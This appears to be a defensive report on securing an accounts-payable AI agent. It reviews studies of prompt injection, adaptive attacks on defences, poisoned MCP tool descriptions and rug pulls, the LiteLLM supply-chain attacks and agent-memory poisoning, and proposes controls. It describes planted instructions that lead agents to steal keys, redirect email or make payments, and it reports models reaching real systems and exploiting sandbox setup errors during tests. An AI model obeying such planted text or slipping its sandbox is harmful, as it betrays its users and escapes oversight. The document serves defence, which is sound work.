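A low attack success rate can be misleading. *SkillHarm* (2026), using 879 attacks, found that agents which seemed safe had mostly never opened the poisoned file. Testers should therefore record whether the agent read the file, and judge its resistance only on runs where it did. The user's request also affects the results. *Beyond the Payload* (2026) found that attacks succeeded most often, and drew the fewest warnings, when the user asked the agent to run a project's tests.

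Asking a person to approve each action protects less than it appears to. In *Agent Skills Enable a New Class of Realistic and Trivially Simple Prompt Injections* (2025), the user chose to allow an action and not be asked again, and the agent then ran a planted backup script without another prompt. In *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026), Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues tested commercial agents and concluded that user approval is not a reliable security boundary, partly because the agent can read text that a page hides from the user.

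Attacks using hidden text of this kind already occur, but they are rare. In *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, Nakibly and Babo (2026) searched 142.7 million issues, code proposals and comments on the code-sharing site GitHub for text that people cannot see but agents receive. They found 43 attacks, about one in 3.3 million items. When they replayed the attacks on five models, one small, fast model carried out 19% of them. After they removed HTML comments, which web pages do not display, no model carried out any of the attacks.

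Any system that reads formatted text should strip out comments, which takes almost no effort. This does break the messaging of projects that coordinate their own agents through comments, and such projects were the source of two-thirds of the hidden text Nakibly and Babo found. Those projects would do better to move the messages elsewhere, since anyone who can post a comment can forge a message.

### What happens when attackers adapt

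Most other defences that are easy to deploy try to make the model, or a filter in front of it, recognise attacks. Their developers usually test them on a fixed list of old attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) instead attacked twelve defences with methods that kept adjusting the attack text until it worked.

| Defence | How it works | Success of adaptive attacks |
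|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks off trusted text from outside text | Over 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the outside text | Over 95% |
| RPO | Adds a protective prompt tuned against known attacks | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model on attacks | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model to keep instructions and data apart | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains a model for agents to ignore instructions in data | 96% |
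| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Separate detectors flag suspicious text | Over 90% for each |
| PIGuard | Separate detector flags suspicious text | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the text stops a model from repeating a secret word | Bypassed in every case |
| MELON | Runs the agent again with a different request and compares its tool calls | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

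RPO and Circuit Breakers target jailbreaks, in which the user is the attacker, so they matter less here. The rates come from different tests, so the table can't be used to rank the defences. The important contrast is with the results for fixed attacks. On AgentDojo, a set of test tasks for agents that use tools, MetaSecAlign's developers had reported that fixed attacks succeeded 2% of the time, while Nasr and colleagues reached 96%. Many of the successful attack texts contained nothing obviously hostile. One presented the attacker's action as a routine step that the agent had to complete before the user's task, and others imitated system messages.

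Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, had reached a similar result with eight defences:

- three detectors: a trained classifier, a language model asked whether the text is an attack, and a filter for improbable wording;
- four changes to the input: a warning, markers around outside text, a repeat of the user's request, and paraphrasing;
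- extra training on failed attacks.

The researchers used 100 test cases and two small models, and tested one of the models with only six of the defences. Without any defence, attacks succeeded 56% of the time on one model and 9% on the other. Extra training cut the success rate on the first from 56% to 12%. The researchers then added strings of text optimised against each defence, and every success rate rose above 50%. This attacker had full access to the model and the defence, which an outsider attacking a commercial system would not have.

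A public competition suggests that newer models resist indirect prompt injection much better. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports about 272,000 attempts by 464 people on 13 models from 2025. Between 0.5% and 8.5% of attempts succeeded, depending on the model. Even against the most robust model, Claude Opus 4.5, at least one attack succeeded in 13 of 37 scenarios, and the attacks that beat it worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time. An attacker can therefore develop an attack on one model and use it against a company that runs another. Commercial coding agents did worse in a much smaller test. *AutoRedClaw* (2026) reports that attacks succeeded in 23.3% of 30 cases against Codex and 16.7% against Claude Code.

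The most demanding recent test comes from Google DeepMind. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) had 16 cooperating AI agents write attacks, with up to 320 tries in each of 100 scenarios. Gemini 4 Argon withstood every try in 66% of scenarios, Gemini 3.8 Flash in 10%, and the open-weight models Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in 1% each. The researchers turned off Google's external filters and did not test models from OpenAI or Anthropic. The attacker's goal was always a harmless but irrelevant tool call, which a model may resist less than a plainly harmful one.

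The same experiment shows how quickly a good test result can become outdated. With 150 tries per scenario, attacking agents built on Gemini 3.8 Flash never beat Gemini 4 Argon, but agents built on Gemini 4 Argon itself beat it in 13% of scenarios. The target was the same in both tests, so a deployer needs to repeat its own tests when better attacking models appear, even if it hasn't changed its own system.

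Filters and training are still worth using because they require few resources and stop careless attacks, though Nasr and colleagues note that detectors also flag a lot of harmless text. But a company that automatically pays invoices receives thousands of outside messages, so it needs a defense that still works when the model is fooled.

### Limiting what outside text can trigger

The alternative is to have ordinary software track where each piece of information came from and check that source before the system acts. If the assistant combines a policy passage with a supplier's email, the software labels the result as outside text, because it may carry the supplier's instructions. The software can then block certain actions based on anything with that label, however convincing the text is.

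*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) describes CaMeL, a system that divides an agent's work between two models. One sees only the user's request and writes a short program of tool calls. The other reads outside text and extracts values such as dates and amounts, but cannot call tools. Separate software runs the program, records where each value came from and checks every call against a policy. A supplier's email can fill in a value but cannot add a step to the program. On AgentDojo, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with this guarantee, compared with 84% for the same kind of agent without protection.

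A lighter design, Progent, leaves the agent unchanged and checks each tool call against a policy. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that when Progent's developers attacked the step in which a language model updates that policy, about 0.5% to 4.2% of attacks succeeded and the agent remained useful. The developers tested their own attacks on GPT-4o, so outsiders may find better ones.

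Both designs depend on a good policy. If the program's steps are to read the account number on the invoice and pay it, CaMeL will pay a forged invoice unless the policy bars account numbers that came from email. Skills are a further difficulty. Schmotz and colleagues point out that these designs rely on the user's request to determine the steps, but a skill adds steps as the agent works. A company that wants firm guarantees has to treat skills as trusted code and review them before use.

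### Rules for the accounts assistant

The wholesaler can turn this into a rule for each source.

| Source | What may enter the context | What it may decide | When to check it again |
|---|---|---|---|
| System instructions | The approved version | How the assistant works, within the limits set on its tools | After any edit or change of model |
| Clerk's request | All of it | Which invoices to process | At each login |
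| Skills and instruction files | Versions whose hash matches the approved copy | The order of steps in a task | After any change to a file or its scripts |
| Policy documents | Passages from files with a named owner | Extra checks on a payment, never fewer | Before indexing each edit, and once a year |
| Supplier mail | Visible text only | The invoice number, date and amount | Every time, as if new |
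| Bank details in the register | None | Where the money goes | When purchasing changes them |
| Supplier remarks | None during payments | Nothing | If anyone connects them to another tool |

The most valuable rule is the one for bank details. The assistant gives the payment tool a supplier number, and the tool itself looks up the account in the register. The model never handles the account number, so no email, policy passage or remark can change it. However, the assistant can no longer act on a genuine notice of new bank details. If 12 of the 400 invoices in a month come with such a notice, and purchasing spends 15 minutes confirming each by phone, the rule adds three hours of work that month.

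A registered supplier can still inflate an invoice and hide an instruction in it telling the assistant to skip comparing the invoice with the purchase order. The payment tool should therefore make that comparison, and the €5,000 limit should be a setting in the tool. If either rule is only written in a policy document, any of the 40 editors can change it, and a planted passage that ranks higher in the search can override it.

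The software should also keep each edit to a policy document out of the index until the file's owner approves it, then add the new version and remove the old version's passages at the same time. Someone should then search the index for a phrase that appeared only in the old version, to confirm that its passages are gone. The assistant should not have permission to write to the policy folder, because if it saved a summary of a supplier's email there, the system would later retrieve it as company policy.

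Once a session has read supplier mail, the assistant should be able to reply only within the same thread, using a fixed template. This rule prevents the assistant from copying planted text to the rest of the company, but a clerk has to write any unusual reply. The wholesaler may decide to relax the rule for suppliers it knows well, but an attacker who takes over one of those suppliers' mailboxes would get the same privileges.

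## Approving tools and services that can change afterwards

Under the rules above, the wholesaler relies on its payment tool to look up each supplier's account and compare each invoice with the purchase order. Both checks run on the vendor's server, so the vendor can change them at any time. IT approved the tool at release. The vendor edited the tool's description 105 days later. Nobody at the wholesaler had approved the new description, but the assistant used it in its next session.

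### How an agent finds and calls a tool

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared format that lets one agent use tools from many makers. A tool's maker supplies an MCP server, a program that offers one or more tools, and the agent's own software connects to it as a client. A payment would go roughly like this:

1. The client connects to the server and asks for its list of tools. Each entry has a name, a description and a schema, which sets out the inputs the tool accepts.
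2. The client puts these entries into the model's context, next to the entries from every other connected server.
3. The model compares the descriptions with the clerk's request, picks a tool and writes a call with the values filled in.
4. The client may show the call to the clerk and wait for approval.
5. The server runs its code and returns a result, which the client adds to the context.

A tool's description is meant to help the model choose a tool, but kayssel points out in *MCP Security* that the model also follows any instructions embedded in the description.

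Some clients ask for approval only once, when the user first adds a server. The user can only judge what the server offers at that time. The vendor can send a different description the next time the client connects, or keep the description and change the code behind it. That code also depends on packages from other developers, who release new versions independently of the vendor.

### The demonstrations of April 2025

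The best-known tests of this weakness are in *MCP Security Notification*, which the security company Invariant Labs published on 1 April 2025. The company's researchers built a tool that added two numbers and connected it to Cursor, a popular coding agent. The tool's description contained a hidden instruction to read the user's login files and pass the contents along in a spare input field, and the agent followed it. Cursor asked the user to confirm the call, but the stolen key was not visible in the simplified summary it displayed.

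In a second test, the researchers connected Cursor to a trusted server with an email tool and to a malicious server with the adding tool. The adding tool's description contained an instruction to send all email to a certain address. The agent then sent every message there, even when the user had named another recipient. The agent did not need to call the malicious tool for this to happen. Invariant Labs calls this shadowing. The wholesaler therefore cannot judge its mail tool in isolation, because the description of a currency converter connected to the same assistant could change where the mail goes.

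The company calls a change after approval a "rug pull". PolicyLayer describes a version that Invariant Labs built the same month, in which a server offered a harmless fact of the day when the user first started it. On the second launch, the server sent a new description with instructions for the agent to forward the user's WhatsApp history to the attacker through a separate, legitimate WhatsApp tool. The attack works against any client that remembers an approval and doesn't check whether the description has changed.

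A company that sells protection for agents ran these demonstrations on one client. They include no success rates and don't show how many published tools contain hidden instructions. Newer models may well refuse such crude requests more often. But the rug pull depends on the client passing on a changed description, which a better model does not prevent. The protocol had not fixed this a year later. Mello (2026), in *MCP rug-pull attack worries mount*, quotes the security researcher Nasser Ali Alzahrani as saying that the MCP specification allows tools to change after approval without notice or renewed consent.

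Ten days after its first warning, Invariant Labs, the company behind these tests, released a scanner that looks for poisoned tool descriptions and rug pulls (*Introducing MCP-Scan*, 2025). A deployer has to keep running such a scanner, because a tool can change after a clean scan just as it can after approval.

### LiteLLM in March 2026

Attackers can compromise a tool without changing its description by changing a package it depends on. In the LiteLLM compromise mentioned earlier, attackers uploaded two malicious versions of the library to PyPI, the public registry for Python packages, on 24 March 2026.

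The attackers reached LiteLLM through Trivy, a program that scans software for vulnerabilities, according to SecurityWeek's *Over 2,500 Organizations Impacted by LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack*. LiteLLM's build system had automatically installed a compromised version of Trivy, which exposed a token that let the attackers publish under LiteLLM's name. The versions they published stole credentials from any machine that installed them.

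The software company FutureSearch was the first to report the attack to PyPI, having found it by luck. *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (FutureSearch, 2026) recounts that an MCP plugin running inside Cursor had pulled in LiteLLM, a dependency chosen by the plugin's maker, not the user. A bug in the malware then started so many processes that the machine crashed.

Accounts differ on how long the malicious versions were available. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) gives about 40 minutes. FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack* gives 46 minutes, with 46,996 downloads. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine, with more than 119,000 downloads. PyPI's figure is probably the best, because PyPI carried out the quarantine. A company checking its own logs should use the widest window, 10:39 to 16:00 UTC. LiteLLM advises anyone who installed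 or upgraded during that period to check, and its *Security Townhall Updates* (2026) puts the final deletion of the packages at the end of it.

PyPI's figures also show how many users were accepting whatever was newest. LiteLLM normally has about 1,700 installations a minute. During the attack, the malicious versions had:

119,000 ÷ 152 minutes ≈ 783 downloads a minute, or about 46% of the normal total

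PyPI concludes that between 40% and 50% of installations were unpinned, meaning they fetched the latest version each time. This assumes the day was otherwise normal. The figure counts downloads, not companies, and one automated build system can download the same package many times a day.

Other packages also exposed their users to the malicious LiteLLM releases. FutureSearch found 2,337 packages on PyPI that depended directly on LiteLLM, of which 2,054 (88%) had version rules that allowed those releases. Most of these rules set a minimum version but no maximum. The packages' developers could protect their own builds with a lock file, which lists the exact version and hash of every package. But that file does not protect people who install the developers' packages, because their installers select versions separately.

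In August, the security company CloudSEK linked the attack to more than 2,500 organisations and 434,000 automated build pipelines. CloudSEK told SecurityWeek that these figures describe reconstructed exposure, which does not prove that attackers got into every organisation listed. The Hacker News' *Malicious LiteLLM Releases Tied to Trivy Hack May Have Exposed 2,100+ Organizations* (2026) instead describes the 434,000 as files that the attackers had captured. Another company, SOCRadar, reported that most of the organisations were probably victims of the earlier Trivy compromise. The number harmed through LiteLLM itself is therefore unknown.

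### LiteLLM in October 2026

LiteLLM rebuilt its release process after the March attack. It separated its build environments and adopted Trusted Publishers, a PyPI feature that replaces long-lived upload tokens with short-lived ones tied to a particular release pipeline. FutureSearch had written that this feature would have prevented the attack. Seven months later, attackers published another malicious version through the new pipeline.

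Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, traces the attack to a mistake on 27 May, when someone at LiteLLM put a configuration file in a public code repository. The file contained the master key to an internal platform for running agents. Colleagues noticed quickly, removed the file and listed the key for revocation, but nobody revoked it. An attacker used the key on 10 October, 136 days after the mistake.

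The platform was an experiment in which agents proposed changes to LiteLLM's code. To do so, they needed a token for GitHub, where the code is stored. Whoever set up the experiment had given it the organisation owner's token, which allowed almost any change to any of the company's repositories. The attacker took that token and used it to obtain two engineers' tokens.

A LiteLLM release normally needs approval from an account tied to a physical device in the office. The company had relaxed this rule that week to ship fixes faster, so any two engineers could start and approve a release. The attacker started the release as one engineer and approved it as the other. Wang notes that someone with the owner's token could have removed the stricter rule anyway.

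| | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious versions | 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 | 1.107.0 |
| Who published them | Attackers, directly to PyPI | LiteLLM's own pipeline, under the attacker's control |
| Time on PyPI | 2 hours 32 minutes by PyPI's account | About 1 hour 43 minutes |
| Downloads | More than 119,000 | About 49,000 |
| Official Docker images | Unaffected | Malicious for about 2 hours 40 minutes |

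A Docker image packages a program together with everything it needs to run. In March, LiteLLM's official image was safe because the company had pinned the packages inside it. In October, the pipeline produced malicious images too. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* that the labels "latest" and "main-stable" both pointed to them. An organisation that had approved "main-stable" out of caution received the malware under that same label.

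Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, cites the cloud security company Wiz for the download count. About four and a half hours after the upload, the attacker was already testing stolen Amazon credentials to see which AI models the credentials could reach. Criminals use credentials like these to run models at the victim's expense. By 26 October, no affected organisation had publicly confirmed a breach.

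The two attacks call for different checks. In March, LiteLLM's GitHub page had no release matching either malicious version, so comparing GitHub with PyPI would have exposed both. In October, LiteLLM's own pipeline "built, signed and published" the malicious version, so a user who verified its signature would have found nothing wrong. The company now signs through the pipeline's identity instead of with a stored key. This makes a signing key harder to steal, but an attacker who controls the pipeline could still obtain a valid signature.

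### Models behind an unchanged name

A hosted model is also a service that its owner can change after approval. If the wholesaler's contractor calls the model by a general name, that name works like Docker's "latest" label and points to whatever the provider currently runs. The fall in GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers, described earlier, is evidence of what could happen to customers in 2023, but it is little evidence of how often providers change models now.

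Such changes are hard to notice because nothing crashes. Cesarano and Monperrus note that operators mostly monitor response times and error rates, which can stay normal while the answers get worse. They also describe hidden dependencies between a prompt and the format of the model's output. Suppose the contractor's software reads dates with the day first, and a new model version writes the month first. The software then reads a due date of 3 April as 4 March and schedules the invoice payment at once.

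A fixed set of test requests can catch larger changes. The contractor might run 200 old invoices through the assistant every night and compare the results with the correct entries. If the assistant normally gets 95% right, chance alone can move the score by about three percentage points in either direction. The test would catch a fall to 85% but could easily miss a fall to 94%. It would also miss any behaviour that appears only in response to a trigger that the test invoices don't contain.

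If a provider offers a dated version name, the contractor should use it and ask exactly what will stay the same under that name. A provider that promises not to change the weights could still compress them, alter its filters or add its own instructions. The contractor should also get in writing how much notice the provider gives before it retires a version, and compare that with how long a full release test takes. If the test takes six weeks and the notice is four, the wholesaler will either run an untested model or stop using the assistant for two weeks.

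Staying on an old version is also a security risk, because newer models have tended to resist planted instructions better. A fixed model name doesn't prove that the provider is serving the promised model, so checking this requires separate tests.

### What stays behind after the session

Disconnecting a tool prevents further calls but does not reverse what earlier calls did. For example, if the accounts assistant schedules a payment for 30 days ahead and IT switches the assistant off tomorrow, the bank will still send the money unless someone cancels the payment.

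Agents with wider permissions can leave more behind:

| What the agent creates | How it can act later | What to record at the time |
|---|---|---|
| File | Another program or agent reads or runs it | Location, hash and session |
| Code commit (a saved change to a program) | It becomes part of later builds | Commit identifier and the request that led to it |
| Account | Someone logs in after the agent is gone | Permissions and a named owner |
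| Scheduled job | It runs at set times without the model | Command, schedule and end date |
| Credential | Its holder can act until it expires or someone revokes it | Permissions, expiry date and every place that stores it |

The malware in the March LiteLLM attack tried to install a backdoor as a background service, which could keep running after the package was deleted. On Kubernetes, a system for running programs across many machines, it also tried to install the backdoor on every machine in the cluster. The stolen credentials kept working until their owners replaced them.

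The October incident is an example of the last row. Someone had granted a credential to an experiment, and it still gave full permissions to anyone who could read it, so nobody had to trick an agent to cause harm. A list of what agents hold would have prompted LiteLLM to ask why an experimental platform needed the rights of the organisation's owner.

### Test systems with a live connection

An AI system can also affect the outside world before its release, because developers give models tools during testing. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that several of its models, including Mythos 5 and an internal research model, had gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner had left the test environment connected to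 the internet. OpenAI had also disclosed that its models reached real systems during safety tests.

A test environment needs the same treatment as a tool. Someone had approved these tests believing the environment was closed, but nobody had confirmed that it was closed when the models ran. The people whose systems the models entered had no part in the approval.

Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 records from its cybersecurity testing. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a new classifier meant to detect models trying to leave a test environment or unexpectedly getting internet access. When the classifier flags an attempt, it blocks the tool call before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

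The company also ran automated monitors over transcripts of recent internal tests and found no case in which a model broke out of its sandbox (a closed environment for running programs) to reach something it was not supposed to. It did find that staff had made errors in setting up sandboxes and that models had used some of these errors, though without compromising any outside system. These results are more reassuring about the sandbox software than about how people configure it. The review covered only tests run in Anthropic's own sandbox tooling, so it doesn't establish how safe a partner's environment is.

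A developer can reduce this risk by having the test software try to reach an outside address just before each run and cancel the run if the attempt succeeds. The check takes seconds, but it can miss a connection that opens later or leads only to certain addresses, so the developer still needs to monitor the run.

### Choosing controls

The controls below would have performed very differently against the three kinds of change.

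| Control | LiteLLM, March | LiteLLM, October | Changed tool description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact version with a hash | Keeps it out | Keeps it out | Blocks it if the client hashes descriptions |
| Three-day wait before installing new versions | Keeps it out | Keeps it out | No effect |
| Comparison with the official release pipeline | Exposes it | Passes it | No effect |
| Renewed approval after every change | Depends on the reviewer | Depends on the reviewer | Likely to catch obvious instructions |
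| Narrow, short-lived credentials | Reduce the damage | Reduce the damage | Limit what the agent can do |
| Outbound connections only to approved addresses | Can block the theft | Can block the theft | Misses misuse of approved tools |
| Full log of tool calls | Little help | Little help | Shows what the agent sent and where |

Pinning a package to a hash is the strongest control and takes little work to set up. Version labels are weaker because their owners can point them at different contents, as the Docker case shows. The main drawback of pinning is that a pinned version keeps its old faults. After the March attack, LiteLLM advised users to pin version 1.82.6 or earlier, or a later release once it had verified one. It later announced a vulnerability in the code that checks API keys, affecting versions 1.81.16 to 1.83.6, so anyone still on 1.82.6 had avoided the malware but was exposed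 to this vulnerability.

Waiting three days before installing new versions would have avoided both attacks, since PyPI blocked the malicious versions within hours. The wait works only if somebody else finds the malware in that time, and it also delays fixes. LiteLLM warns that attackers with AI agents can use a published fix to work out the vulnerability, and it now gives some customers the most serious fixes privately before publishing them. PyPI recommends pairing the wait with a vulnerability scanner so that security updates can skip the wait.

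Invariant Labs recommends that the client store a hash of the approved tool description and check the current description against it before use. The hash should also cover the tool's name and input schema, because the model reads those too. The vendor can still change the code on its server without changing the hash. The wholesaler can run its own copy of the server if the vendor allows it, but then IT has to install the updates. Otherwise, the wholesaler should put the most important check where the vendor cannot change it. For example, its bank could accept payments only to accounts on a list that purchasing maintains.

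If the assistant uses six servers, each server changes twice a month, and a proper review takes 15 minutes, then re-approving the servers after every change takes three hours a month. Most changes will be spelling corrections or new examples, and people who approve dozens of harmless changes tend to stop reading them. *S3C2 Summit 2025-09* (Rahman, Acar and colleagues, 2026) summarises a discussion among ten practitioners, who already had more alerts about dependencies than they could handle.

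The same group discussed comparing what a new version of a package can do with what the previous version could, such as opening files, starting processes or using the network. This would help reviewers decide which updates to examine. An update that adds network access to a date-formatting tool deserves an hour of review, while one that only rewords an error message may need none. However, the method would be less likely to flag a malicious update to LiteLLM, because a library for calling models already has good reason to use the network and read access keys.

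**Credentials.** The agents in LiteLLM's experiment needed permission to propose code changes. A separate service account limited to that task would have given the attacker far less access. A 90-day expiry on the exposed master key would also have disabled it by 25 August, more than six weeks before the attacker used it.

Short credential lifetimes give less protection when an attacker acts quickly. The October attacker began testing stolen credentials four and a half hours after the upload, when one-day credentials would still have worked but most one-hour credentials would have expired. Short lifetimes also require extra software to issue new credentials, and when that software fails, every agent that relies on it stops working.

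Rahman and colleagues also report interest in cutting off a build's network access once it has downloaded its packages. The timing would have mattered for the March malware, because FutureSearch found that version 1.82.8 ran during installation, when a build that downloads and installs in one step would still have had its connection open. Downloading and installing therefore need to be separate steps, with the network turned off between them. Containers, which keep programs on one machine apart, also need testing, since Eykholt and colleagues found one commercial agent platform where data from one session remained available to later ones.

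The practitioners also worried about MCP servers on programmers' own machines, where every password the programmer uses may also be stored. Some favour temporary development machines in the cloud. These limit what malware can steal and how long it can stay, though many programmers will find them slower or less convenient than their own laptops.

Logs should record the complete inputs of every call, because in the shadowing test the false email address appeared only there. They should also record which version of the description the model had read. Complete logs can expose credentials, however. In March 2026, a few days before the first attack, LiteLLM found that under certain settings its logs could include access keys in plain text, which administrators and anyone with access to the monitoring system could read. The logging software should therefore remove credentials before saving anything.

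Someone also has to review the logs. Wang believes the October attacker switched between stolen identities to avoid leaving conspicuous entries in the audit log. LiteLLM learned of the attack only after the malicious release was public.

The wholesaler still has to decide what to do when a hash no longer matches. If the payment tool's hash changes, the client should disconnect the tool, and clerks should enter payments by hand until IT has compared the two versions. Manual entry is a nuisance on most days and a serious problem at the end of the month, when most invoices fall due. IT could ask the vendor to announce changes a week ahead and not to make them in the last five working days of the month. If the vendor refuses, the wholesaler needs enough trained clerks to pay its suppliers without the assistant.

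## Governing what an agent remembers

Memory ranks first in the wholesaler's risk register but has no owner. Anyone whose email the assistant reads can add to it, and its notes never expire. Memory can also bypass the rules for context. Once the assistant has read supplier mail in a session, it may reply only within the same thread. But if it saves a note from that mail, the supplier's words can appear a month later in a session where it has read no mail and the restriction doesn't apply.

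### Retrieve, act, write

An agent with persistent memory repeats three steps. First, the software retrieves stored items that seem relevant to the request and puts them in the context. The agent then does the task. Finally, the software writes something about the session to memory.

Designs differ mostly in what they write and what they bring back. Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, compared five open-source systems, set up as follows:

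| System | What it writes after a session | What it adds to a later context |
|---|---|---|
| Mem0 (extracted facts) | Short facts that a model picks out | Up to 20 matching facts |
| A-MEM (linked notes) | A note on the session, with links to related notes, which it may also revise | Five notes, counting linked ones |
| Graphiti (graph) | The session's text, plus the people and things in it and the relations between them | Ten relations, without the text |
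| Letta (layered memory) | A conversation history, an archive and a small core | The whole core, plus five results from each other layer |
| Memora (facts with sources) | Facts linked to the sessions they came from | Matching facts, often with those sessions |

Many agents also use compaction, in which the model summarizes a conversation that has grown too long for the context and the agent continues from the summary. If the software saves that summary, a sentence from a supplier can enter the agent's memory without anyone deciding to store it.

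Researchers were attacking agent memory by 2024. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) cites two early results. AgentPoison (2024) succeeded at least 80% of the time after poisoning less than 0.1% of a memory store, though the attacker needed direct access to the store. MINJA (2025) needed only ordinary conversation with the agent and succeeded 76.8% of the time. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* lists 2025 demonstrations of attacks on two commercial products, Google's Gemini and Amazon Bedrock.

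### One planted text, many later tasks

Those early success rates are weak evidence of how long a planted memory keeps working. Yang and colleagues built 155 sequences of tasks, each 3 to 60 sessions long, covering office work, travel, banking and workplace chat. In the main tests, they added one planted text to the result of a single tool call in the first session. The text was an instruction to take a specific action, such as sending $10 to a certain account or recommending a certain hotel. They planted nothing after that, so any effect in a later session had to come through memory.

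Of the 155 sequences, 93 covered one kind of work and 31 mixed all four kinds. The other 31 repeated the mixed tasks after about 50 harmless conversations had filled the memory.

The researchers also had a model rewrite the planted text for each memory system, using results from a separate practice environment. The table shows how this optimised text performed in the 93 single-domain sequences, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna as the agent.

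| System | Stored the text | Retrieved it, share of later tasks | Acted on it when retrieved | Acted on it, share of all later tasks | Sequences affected at least once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 97.85% | 93.37% | 47.13% | 44.01% | 70.97% |
| Letta | 95.70% | 72.21% | 64.06% | 46.26% | 50.54% |
| Memora | 98.92% | 92.81% | 32.07% | 29.76% | 66.67% |
| Mem0 | 77.42% | 71.65% | 29.33% | 21.02% | 39.78% |
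| Graphiti | 100.00% | 30.61% | 30.41% | 9.31% | 30.11% |

The share of all later tasks is the retrieval rate multiplied by the rate of acting on what the system retrieved:

A-MEM: 0.9337 × 0.4713 ≈ 0.44

Graphiti: 0.3061 × 0.3041 ≈ 0.09

Over 20 later tasks, that is an average of roughly 9 unwanted actions with A-MEM and 2 with Graphiti. The planted text had no effect in 29% of the A-MEM sequences, so the rate in the others was higher than 44%.

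Graphiti did best even though it stored the planted text every time. It returns only relations between people and things, and these often omit the planted text. In one banking run, the saved session contained the planted text word for word, but the relations that Graphiti returned did not. An investigator who finds planted text in a store therefore can't infer how often it reached the model.

Optimising the text made a large difference. Without optimisation, the agent acted on the text in 21% of later tasks with A-MEM and 15% with Letta. The results also depended on the model. With GPT-5.4-mini, the optimised text worked in 49% of later tasks with Memora but in only 0.28% with Graphiti, although Graphiti retrieved it in 38%. Deployers therefore have to test their own combination of model and memory system.

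### What a fuller memory changes

The planted text had much less effect when the agent did varied work, and even less when its memory was already full of other things.

| System | Mixed tasks: share of later tasks | Mixed tasks: sequences affected | After about 50 harmless sessions: share of later tasks | After about 50 harmless sessions: sequences affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 8.24% | 46.77% | 4.66% | 31.45% |
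| Letta | 14.29% | 37.90% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Memora | 8.44% | 60.48% | 5.32% | 45.16% |
| Mem0 | 6.43% | 32.26% | 2.58% | 21.77% |
| Graphiti | 2.73% | 25.00% | 1.54% | 12.90% |

Most of the fall from 44% to A-MEM's rate of 4.66% came from mixing the tasks. The harmless sessions account for the step from 8.24% to 4.66%. They competed with the planted text for space in the context, so A-MEM retrieved that text in 38% of later tasks instead of 70%, but the agent still acted on it in about 12% of the cases where it appeared. A rate of 4.66% is about one unwanted action in 20 tasks, and nearly a third of the sequences had at least one, which may be enough to cause harm if the action is a payment.

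A new assistant with an almost empty memory is probably more exposed than one that has worked for months, but how much accumulated memory protects an assistant varies between systems. In another test, the researchers planted the text halfway through the single-domain sequences instead of at the start. Letta's rate fell from 46% to 7%, while Mem0's rose from 21% to 25%.

Letta's result of zero should be read with similar caution. Letta includes its core memory in every context, and the harmless conversations seem to have kept the planted text out of that memory. In the mixed sequences without those earlier conversations, the text often did reach core memory. The agent was then still acting on it in about 15% of tasks more than 30 sessions later, while the rates for the other four systems had dropped.

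### How poison spreads

A planted memory can lead to more corrupted memories. When an agent acts on it, the software may save a record of that session, which later looks like a precedent for repeating the action. A system that revises old notes can also copy the planted text into a note that was harmless.

Yang and colleagues tracked this by separating the original entries from later ones. With the optimised text, A-MEM retrieved only the original in 37% of the tasks where poison appeared, the original along with later copies in 50%, and only copies in 13%. Deleting the original would therefore leave copies that had already appeared in 63% of those tasks.

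When several people share a memory, text planted through one person's account can also affect the others. *MemPoison* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes workplace assistants that keep one memory for a whole chat channel, so a message from any member, or from a hijacked account, can change the answers that everyone gets. Many such systems save only what seems important and reword it first, but the planted text can survive both steps. The researchers made their trigger resemble a name, because models usually copy names unchanged, and tied it to the false claim in one sentence so that the system saved both together. Their attack succeeded in up to 95% of cases.

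Agents can also pass memories to one another. *Forget to Improve* (2026) tests agents that run on small devices and share what they learn. Poisoning between agents fell from about 64% to 3% when the software used each entry's origin to decide how much to trust it. The attack in that study could reach memory only through this trust check, so an attacker who could bypass the check might do better.

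### False memories from an ordinary document

*Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, May 2026) studies sleeper memories. The attack begins when a user asks an assistant to read a document. Hidden text in the document makes the assistant save a false memory about the user, for example that they always want exported files uploaded to a certain address. The attacker cannot see the memory store and takes no part in later conversations.

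The researchers used an automated search to find a reusable template for the hidden text, then tested it on 700 pairs, each made up of a document and a false memory. The false memory concerned the user's tastes, beliefs or style in 500 pairs, and actions the agent should take in the other 200. The first two columns of figures show how often the model saved the false memory using its own memory tool. The last column shows how often an agent with such a memory in its context acted on it when a later request was on a related subject.

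| Model | Saved, behaviour | Saved, actions | Acted on it later |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 91.5% | 79% |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 97.0% | 83% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 96.2% | 88.5% | 80% |
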